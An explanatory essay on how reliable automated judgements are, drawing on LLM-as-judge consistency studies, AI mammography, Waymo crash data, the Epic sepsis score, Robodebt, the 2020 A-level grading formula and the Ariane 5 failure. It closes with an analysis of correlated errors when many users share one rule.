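In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's models rate metaphors in two sessions, on qualities such as familiarity. The ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.97 or more when the researchers sent requests directly from a program, but at only 0.66 to 0.91 when they used one of the same models through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. The lowest of these correlations is close to the 0.63 for pathologists who rated the same biopsies twice, although rating metaphors is a very different task. The same model can therefore be extremely consistent or fairly inconsistent, depending on how people access it.

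Consistency also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had several models grade the same material three times. None was very consistent at checking summaries for errors, although the newer and larger models did better and one, Qwen 3, came close to the usual threshold for good agreement. The models were much less consistent when comparing chatbots' answers. Qwen 3, the most consistent on that task, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 per cent of cases.

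Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared models with people. They asked 13 models which of two answers to a question was better, then swapped the order and asked again. A consistent judge would pick the same answer both times. The easy pairs had answers from models of very different ability, while the hard pairs had two answers from a single model. Twenty graduate students judged a sample of the same pairs.

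| Judge | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

Seven of the 13 models were more consistent than the students on easy pairs, but only three were more consistent on hard pairs, one of them by just a tenth of a percentage point.

The comparison is a little unfair to the students. To stop them relying on memory, Feng and colleagues had a different student judge each order of a pair. The 33.2 per cent therefore includes disagreement between students as well as each student's own inconsistency, whereas each model was compared only with itself. One student judging both orders might have been more consistent than the table suggests. But an organisation that replaced a pool of graders with one model would also remove the disagreement between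 graders.

Feng and colleagues also reduced inconsistency by 16.1 per cent by having a model write down its criteria for a question once and then apply them to every pair of answers. This did not require looking inside the model. The effect seems similar to the one in Peters's example, where a loan officer becomes more predictable once he has committed himself to a reason.

Models also tend to agree with one another. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, found much more disagreement between people than between models, even when the models belonged to different families and received differently worded prompts. This agreement is good for equal treatment, but it makes a second model less useful as a check on the first, since comparing the two would not reveal a mistake that both make.

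AI models do not agree perfectly when they grade the same answer. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in German public administration, used three models as graders. Scores for the same answer differed two to four times as much between graders as between repeated runs of one grader. On one measure, a Mistral model gave an average score of 0.898 and a small OpenAI model gave 0.823. Switching models would therefore change an office's results more than rerunning the old one, and the change would be systematic.

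### Consistent and wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) tested how well a model's consistency indicates the quality of its judgements. Nine people and two small language models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the people's average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
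| Average difference from the people's score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average bias | 23.0 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

The more consistent model's judgements were further from people's. Noise among the people can't explain this, because the average correlation between any two people's judgements was 0.967.

Someone could remove most of LLaMA's bias by subtracting 23 points from each score, without knowing how the model works. The correlation with people's scores would stay at 0.275, because the model would still rank the answers in the same order. On mathematics questions the correlation was only 0.026, and no fixed correction could improve it.

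Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is much weaker than either, and a newer grader might have had no trouble with them. The nine people also agreed far more than human graders usually do. Feng and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which agreement was 63 and 66 per cent. Tiwari's results show that a very consistent grader can be a poor one, but they do not show how often this happens with the best current models.

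Models can also share human weaknesses. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), experts and language models rated how well people with neurodevelopmental disorders functioned and decided whether to grant them disability benefits. In neither group was there a significant relationship between how serious they rated a person's difficulties and whether they granted benefits, although one would expect more serious difficulties to lead to more grants. The models also rated their own intellectual humility much higher than the experts rated theirs. Among the experts, at least, those who claimed more humility did not make decisions that fitted their ratings of functioning any better.

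### Why the same question can get different answers

A network with fixed weights ought to give the same output for the same input, so it may seem strange that a language model can disagree with itself. Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and gives every candidate for the next word a score *z*. The software then picks a word at random, with probabilities that depend on a setting called the temperature, *T*:

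P(word *i*) = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

If only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first word 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. At zero, by convention, the software always picks the word with the highest score.

Even then the answer can change, because computers round numbers and the total can depend on the order in which they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

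A computer that always added numbers in the same order would make the same rounding errors every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why this often doesn't happen. To save time, the company running a model processes many users' prompts together in a batch. The size of the batch can affect the order of the additions, so the scores for one person's prompt can depend slightly on how many other people are using the system. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this matters when the two highest-scoring words are almost tied, because a difference in the last digit can then decide which one is chosen. Every later word depends on the ones before it, so one different early word can lead to quite a different answer.

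A company may also change its model without telling users. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists these silent updates as a source of variation, alongside random sampling and rounding.

Engineers understand most of these sources of variation very well, and none of them resembles a judge's mood. They can fix the temperature, keep using one version and, with some loss of speed, make the arithmetic independent of the batch. The system would then be perfectly repeatable but still opaque, because these changes affect the software around the network and don't explain its weights.

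A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt could still react to trivial differences between prompts. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested the effect of adding casual filler words to text that models had to judge, with random sampling switched off in the models the researchers ran themselves. The filler words changed about 12 per cent of a Llama model's verdicts and about 2 per cent of a GPT model's. Newer and larger models were generally less sensitive.

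### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

Graders' mistakes mostly do little harm. The strongest evidence from a setting where mistakes can be fatal is a Swedish trial, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer from each scan and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk.

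The radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual two radiologists, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that they also did 44 per cent fewer readings.

These percentages need some care. Nobody knows how many cancers a group of women really has, so the researchers counted those found at screening plus interval cancers, which doctors diagnose before the next screening is due. If *D* is the number found at screening and *I* the number of interval cancers, the detection rate is

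*D* / (*D* + *I*)

This rate can rise in two ways. The software might find dangerous tumours that would otherwise have become interval cancers, which lowers *I*, or extra tumours so slow-growing that they would never have caused trouble, which only raises *D*. Suppose radiologists find 74 cancers and miss 26, a rate of 74 per cent. If software found another 30 harmless tumours and none of the 26, the rate would rise to 104/130, or 80 per cent, but no patient would be better off.

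In the trial, interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The results establish quite firmly that screening with AI was no worse and took much less work. They are weaker evidence that it prevented serious illness.

The trial also tested radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't show how the software would have performed alone. A radiologist could, for instance, dismiss a mark that was obviously a scar. The results can help a hospital decide how to organise its screening, but they don't show whether machines are more reliable than people.

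None of this required anyone to explain how the network recognises a tumour. Because assignment was random, the difference in results must come from the screening method or from chance. A hospital can act on it much as doctors in Shen's example rely on electrocardiogram machines.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its software relies heavily on neural networks, and the company has the longest public record of driverless operation in America.

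Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared that record with human driving in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, which covers driving up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. Crashes that caused serious injuries were 85 per cent less common, but so few occurred that the true reduction could be anywhere from 39 to 99 per cent.

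The researchers worked for Waymo, so their choice of benchmark matters. They estimated human crash rates from police reports in the same cities, left out motorways, and adjusted for the streets where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the federal government, while human drivers often don't tell the police about theirs. The researchers corrected for this using a published estimate of how many injury crashes go unreported. If that estimate is too high, Waymo's advantage is smaller than it looks, but the estimate would have to be very wrong to account for a difference of 80 or 90 per cent.

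The benchmark also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Including them is fair when judging whether the taxis make streets safer, but it makes the benchmark less useful to a careful, sober driver who wonders whether the software drives better than she does.

The record is too short to show how often Waymo's cars kill people. In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven, so even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was lower. Waymo also changed its software many times over the 56.7 million miles, so the figures combine results from many versions of the system.

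A whole fleet can also share the same mistake. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars had wrongly predicted how it would move. Two human drivers might also have made that mistake, but the second would not necessarily have reasoned the same way as the first. Waymo updated every car and filed a recall in February 2024.

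Its engineers could identify the fault there without understanding the whole system, because the car's records showed which prediction had failed. Another fault was harder to remove. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. It had already changed the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations afterward. Once a repair works, every car gets it, which is an advantage over human drivers, who have to learn one at a time.

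### A sepsis score in a new hospital

Swedish radiologists and Phoenix taxis were tested where they work, but a system with a good record often runs into problems when it is used somewhere else. Epic, which makes medical records software for many American hospitals, sold them a warning score for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

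In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

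Distribution shift is not the only possible explanation, because Epic and the Michigan researchers had also defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied partly on hospital billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. A score can predict sepsis fairly well under one definition and badly under the other, even in the same hospital.

In 2022, the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis score. The new version used a more standard definition of sepsis and relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

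The change concerning antibiotics matters because a doctor who orders them often suspects an infection already. A score that counts the order may therefore look accurate while giving her little new information. Someone reading the formula could have noticed this before any hospital used it. The formula was a weighted sum and, like COMPAS, was opaque to outsiders mainly because its maker did not publish it. Testing at Michigan revealed the poor performance only after hundreds of hospitals had started using the score.

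### When the system changes

A good record applies only to the version of a system that was tested, and companies often replace versions. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem at Salesforce, a software company that uses Google's Gemini models to grade recordings of customer-service calls. Three people and one Gemini model graded 209 recordings on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. For six of the eight qualities, the model's grade was within a point of the people's average in at least 60 per cent of recordings.

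The researchers then swapped in two newer models and changed nothing else. One came closer to the people's grades and met that standard on all eight qualities. The other, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the recordings about as well as before but gave markedly lower grades for several qualities. A manager who watched only the average grade might have thought that customer service had suddenly got worse. Sayyad and colleagues recommend rechecking the grades against people's whenever the model changes.

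They also argue that a model is steadier than people because it doesn't get tired or gradually change its standards. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They did measure disagreement among the people, whose average grades for the clarity of speech ranged from 3.74 to 4.85.

One of their tests revealed a blind spot that normal calls, on which the model did well, might never have revealed. They distorted eight good recordings by cutting off the loudest parts. The people lowered their grade for audio clarity on all eight, but the model didn't lower its clarity grade on any. It did lower its grades for naturalness and overall quality on four of them, so it apparently detected the distortion but graded it as a different kind of problem.

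When a hospital updates its software, it can run the new version on every scan the old one has read, an advantage it doesn't have when a new radiologist takes over. Suppose it has 10,000 scans with known diagnoses, and the two versions disagree on 50. The hospital then has only those 50 to examine. If the new version is right on 35 of them and the old one on 15, the update has gained 20 correct readings.

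But the 10,000 scans come from the past, so they can't show how either version would handle a new type of scanner. They also can't rule out dangerous mistakes rarer than about 3 in 10,000. A hospital that needs stronger assurance could wait for more cases, keep a radiologist involved as the Swedish trial did, or try to learn enough about how the software works to predict what it will do. The antibiotics in the sepsis score are a small example of what the last option might catch. Nobody can yet do this completely for networks as large as the ones that read mammograms or drive taxis.

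## Fully specified rules that failed in use

Anyone who read the formula behind Epic's sepsis score could have noticed the problem with antibiotics before a hospital used it, but people can read a rule and still let it do harm. The officials and engineers who ran an Australian debt scheme, an English grading formula and the guidance software of a European rocket could read every step. All three failed badly, and official reviews later examined why.

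### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, the system compared the income that people on benefits reported every fortnight with their annual income from tax records. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

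Annual income doesn't show when in the year a person earned it. The scheme therefore relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written by someone who prepared an expert report for the later inquiry, points out that averaging implicitly assumes people on benefits earn steadily all year. Many don't, especially casual workers and students.

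A simplified benefit shows how this creates a false debt. Suppose the benefit pays $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. Then she loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full $550 each time. Her annual income is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been

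550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $125

The rule concludes that the government overpaid her by $425 in each of 13 fortnights, and it bills her for $5,525. She owes nothing.

The same rule gives the right answer for a man who earns $400 every fortnight and never reports it. He receives $125 too much each time, and averaging gives that exact amount. If officials had tested the rule only on people with steady jobs, they would have found nothing wrong. The rule was also consistent, but it could not distinguish the woman's case from the very different case of someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, because their annual incomes were the same.

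The Australian government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people under the robodebt scheme, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reported that it collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people. A statement by a later government, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at over 500,000. Some people went without food or took their own lives because of the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

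The fault in the Robodebt scheme could be found without examining a computer program. The summary of the official inquiry's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, says the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging when individuals challenged their debts. The government kept using it for everyone else. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, almost three years after the criticism became widespread, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful around the same time.

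Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Many people foresaw the scheme's failures, so Robodebt does little to undermine the idea that people can foresee the failures of a rule they understand. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that a fault in a readable rule will be repaired once somebody finds it, because the people who understood the problem did not have the power to stop the scheme and those who did have it failed to act.

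### England's A-level grades

Most English students take A-level exams at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the students in that subject.

The teachers were generous. They gave the top grade, A*, to 13.9 per cent of entries, compared with 7.7 per cent in the 2019 exams. Ofqual wanted grades to mean the same as in other years and at every school, so it used a formula to adjust them. Ofqual published the method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For each school, subject and grade *k*, the formula predicted the share of students who should get that grade or better:

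*P*ₖ = *c*ₖ + *r* (*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)

Here *c*ₖ is the share of the school's past students who got grade *k* or better. The term *q*ₖ is the share that national patterns would predict for this year's students, based on their exam results at 16, and *p*ₖ is the same prediction for the past students. The factor *r* is the share of this year's students or of the past students, whichever is lower, whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

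Ofqual worked through the example of a school with 35 students in a subject. In previous years, 42.7 per cent had achieved a B or better. The prediction was 43.7 per cent for the new students and 38.3 per cent for the old ones, and *r* was 0.89, so

*P*_B = 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) ≈ 47.5 per cent

That is 16.6 students out of 35, so the formula gave at least a B to the top 17 students in the teachers' ranking, before a final adjustment to bring the national results into line. The teachers' proposed grades made no difference in a group this size.

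The hidden assumption was that a school's results would change only as much as its students' average earlier results had. Suppose nobody at a school has achieved an A* in a subject for three years, and this year's 30 students are like their predecessors except for one brilliant girl, whose earlier results put her in the top tenth. In Ofqual's illustrative figures, 36 per cent of such students got an A*, so she raises the school's predicted share of A* grades from zero to only about 0.36/30, or 1.2 per cent. One A* among 30 students would be 3.3 per cent, so awarding none is closer to the prediction. Unless the final adjustment raises her grade, she cannot get an A*, even if her teachers are certain she deserved one.

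Ofqual knew about this problem. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that staff had looked for ways to identify such students in advance (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). Lawyers advised that extra rules for them would be arbitrary, so Ofqual planned to rely on appeals.

Ofqual had tested 11 approaches on data from 2019, with fairly encouraging results. In schools with at least ten students in a subject, the approach it chose put more than 90 per cent of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects. But an error of one grade can mean that a student loses a university place. Ofqual also assumed in the tests that teachers would rank their students correctly, which it had no way to check.

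Ofqual's report shows that the final grade was lower than the teachers' in 39.1 per cent of 718,276 cases, or about 281,000. About 25,000 of these were lower by two grades or more, and only 2.2 per cent of all grades went up. The teachers' grades were too high overall, so a lowered grade was not necessarily a mistake. Taylor gave MPs the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss the A in the exam. Without an exam, a formula has to select those 200, and each of them can reasonably say that they would probably have got the A.

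The exception for small groups caused more trouble. When a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, taking past years into account, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' generous grades, and for the smallest groups it used only those grades. This helped private schools, which more often have small classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, by 2.0 at comprehensives and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Taylor replied that private schools would have had an even bigger advantage if Ofqual had simply accepted every teacher's grade. He may well be right, but students compared their results with those at other schools, not with what teachers' grades alone would have produced.

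MPs had asked for the formula on 7 July to allow time for public scrutiny. According to Robert Halfon, who chaired their committee, Ofqual did not publish the details until 13 August, the day students got their results. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation found that hardly anyone had checked individual results before release, although it was predictable that some would differ sharply from the teachers' grades. Similar models in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also lost public confidence.

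Four days after results day, the government announced that students would get their teachers' grades after all. This didn't fix the problem, because it replaced a formula that was too hard on some students with grades that Ofqual already considered too high. One MP on the committee said he was now getting more complaints about the reversal than about the original results. A better understanding of the formula would not have produced a good one either, because no calculation based on a school's history and a teacher's ranking can identify which students would have had a bad day in the exam hall.

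### Ariane 5

The failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket is stronger evidence against the claim about foresight, because engineers had looked for the kind of fault that destroyed it. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds into the flight, the rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened.

Ariane 5 had two guidance units that measured its position and movement, one active and one backup. Both ran the same software, which was almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. Part of it had to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large to fit.

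The software followed its specification, which required a unit to report any such error and shut down. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit did so for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit then sent an error report, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that did not exist.

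The calculation that caused the failure served no purpose after liftoff. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a feature that let Ariane 4 restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Launch crews had used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

The engineers had examined every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that each of these had either a physical limit or a large margin of safety. They were wrong about one of the three, horizontal speed, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against Ariane 5's flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave that flight path out of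 the specification for the guidance units.

The engineers therefore understood the program well but were wrong about the conditions it would run in. A formal proof might not have helped, because it would have assumed the range of speeds in the specification. The program was stable in the ordinary sense and did exactly what it had done on Ariane 4, but the conditions had changed and that behaviour was no longer correct.

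The supplier would have exposed the fault with a fairly simple test, putting a guidance unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight. In 1992 the project had also dropped a plan to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, and it used software imitations instead. Testing could have revealed the fault even if no engineer suspected this particular variable.

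After the rocket crashed, understanding the program greatly helped the Board find the cause. The Board started work on 13 June and had a complete explanation by 19 July, after reading the memory of the recovered guidance units, examining the code and reproducing the failure in a simulation. If the units had contained a large neural network, investigators might have found which output was wrong without ever learning why it was wrong.

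### A false lesson that doctors caught

Reading a rule can also prevent harm, as it did with a pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case in 2015, and Aaron Bornstein retells it in Nautilus. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center trained several kinds of model on past cases to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients without admitting them. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another method produced rules that people could read.

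One of those rules was that doctors should send home pneumonia patients who had asthma. Doctors at the hospital knew that asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, so they sent such patients straight to intensive care. This worked so well that the patients hardly ever developed severe complications.

Suppose 10 in 100 pneumonia patients without asthma develop complications. Among patients with asthma, 20 in 100 would develop them with ordinary care, but the hospital gives these patients intensive care, and only 5 in 100 do. Its records include the rates of 10 and 5, but not the 20 that would have occurred with ordinary care. A model trained on these records correctly learns that patients with asthma had fewer complications. If doctors then used the model to send those patients home, 20 in 100 would become seriously ill.

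The hidden assumption was that future patients would be treated like past ones, even though the model was meant to change their treatment. Caruana and colleagues were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, but it would have been much harder to find there. Someone could have added asthma to a few patients' records and rerun the network to see whether the predicted risk fell, but they would first have had to suspect asthma, and the readable rule gave them a reason to.

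Inspection worked because the rule used a word that doctors understood and contradicted something they already knew from outside the data. They also read it before anyone relied on it, and no government department or launch schedule prevented them from rejecting it. If the model had learned an equally false rule about an obscure blood measurement, the doctors could have read it just as easily but might have seen no reason to object.

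Finding the fault did not give the team the data to repair the model. They would have needed to know how patients with asthma do without intensive care, and the hospital had rightly not withheld that care. They could delete the rule, but a model that ignored asthma would still underestimate the danger to these patients.

### When everyone uses the same rule

Robodebt and the A-level formula did so much damage partly because each applied one rule to a whole country. Suppose 100 benefit offices each write their own policy, and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, 5 offices will be wrong on average, with a standard deviation of

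√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2

so the number will usually be between 3 and 7. Now suppose all the offices adopt a single rule with the same 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The average is still 5, but that number of wrong offices never occurs. Either none of them is wrong or all 100 are.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If *n* offices each have a probability *p* of being wrong and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the variance in the number of wrong offices is

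*n* *p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation for the 100 offices from 2.2 to 7.2. With a single shared rule, the correlation is 1 and the standard deviation is 21.8.

Shared faults also make backups less useful. If each of two guidance units fails on one flight in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. If instead a tenth of the failures have a cause that affects both units, both fail on about one flight in 10,000. The Ariane engineers had planned for random hardware faults, which a second unit protects against well, but the second unit ran the same software and so gave no protection against a mistake in it.

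*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that an algorithm shared by several companies can be more accurate than each company's own judgement, so that every company prefers it, and still lead to worse hiring overall. The paper analyses companies that hire in turn from the same applicants. If the second company uses the same ranking as the first, it has to take the next applicant on the list, whereas if it makes its own ranking, it may find someone good whom the first company overlooked.

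In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) tested commercial systems that process text, images and speech, and found some inputs that every available system got wrong. Improvements to individual systems over time rarely reduced the number of these shared failures. Such failures could harm loan applicants, for example. If three banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good applicants, all three will refuse only 1 good applicant in 1,000 when their mistakes are independent, but 100 in 1,000 when they use the same system.

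Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

### Whether a shared fault is easier to fix

Defenders of shared rules can reply that a fault in a single rule is easier to notice and has to be fixed only once. This is a good reply if correction really is faster. Suppose a bad policy in a single office takes 24 months to discover and correct. Five bad offices then do 120 office-months of harm. A bad shared rule that lasts only 12 months does 1,200 office-months of harm across 100 offices, but the chance that the shared rule is bad is just 5 per cent, so the average harm is 60 office-months. If a bad rule lasts 52 months, as Robodebt did, the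 average is 260.

| Case | Rule took effect | Problem became widely known | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | By the end of 2016 | Government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 |
| A-level formula | 13 August 2020 | Within days | Government dropped it on 17 August 2020 |
| Ariane 5 software | 4 June 1996 | Within a minute | Inquiry explained the fault on 19 July 1996 |

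The reply is fairly convincing for the A-level formula, because hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and many could compare them with what their teachers expected. It is also convincing for Ariane 5, but only for later flights, since the first rocket was lost.

Robodebt is the counterexample, since its notices reached people separately over several years and some could not answer them because of disability or distress. Faults in a shared rule can also be harder to spot because every office makes the same error. If five offices in 100 start sending strange bills, anyone who compares offices will notice, but if all 100 send them, no office looks unusual.

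Correcting a faulty rule also means compensating the people it harmed. The Australian government could have stopped averaging incomes in a day, just as Waymo can update all its cars at once, but compensating people took far longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records payments of about $112 million in 2022, and a court approved another $475 million only in June 2026, more than six years after averaging had stopped.

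### Failures without a failure rate

These cases are known because disasters prompt inquiries, so they cannot show how often readable rules fail. Three failures would be 10 per cent of 30 rules but 0.01 per cent of 30,000, and nobody has counted the rules that worked. The pneumonia model, by contrast, became famous because inspection succeeded. Doctors may have read other models and missed a false pattern, and nobody would have written about those cases.

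Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An inquiry that knows which assumption failed can search the records for people who questioned it, but people also question assumptions that turn out to be sound. The Ariane inquiry noted that reviewers in a project of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems and potential failures, and that a software mistake like this one is not easy to spot among them.

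The cases also don't compare rules with people. The students' alternative was their teachers' grades, which were flawed too, and nobody knows how many false debts human officials would have raised from the same tax records. To find out how reliable readable rules are, researchers would have to list a large number of them before their results were known, then track them all alongside similar decisions that people made without a rule.
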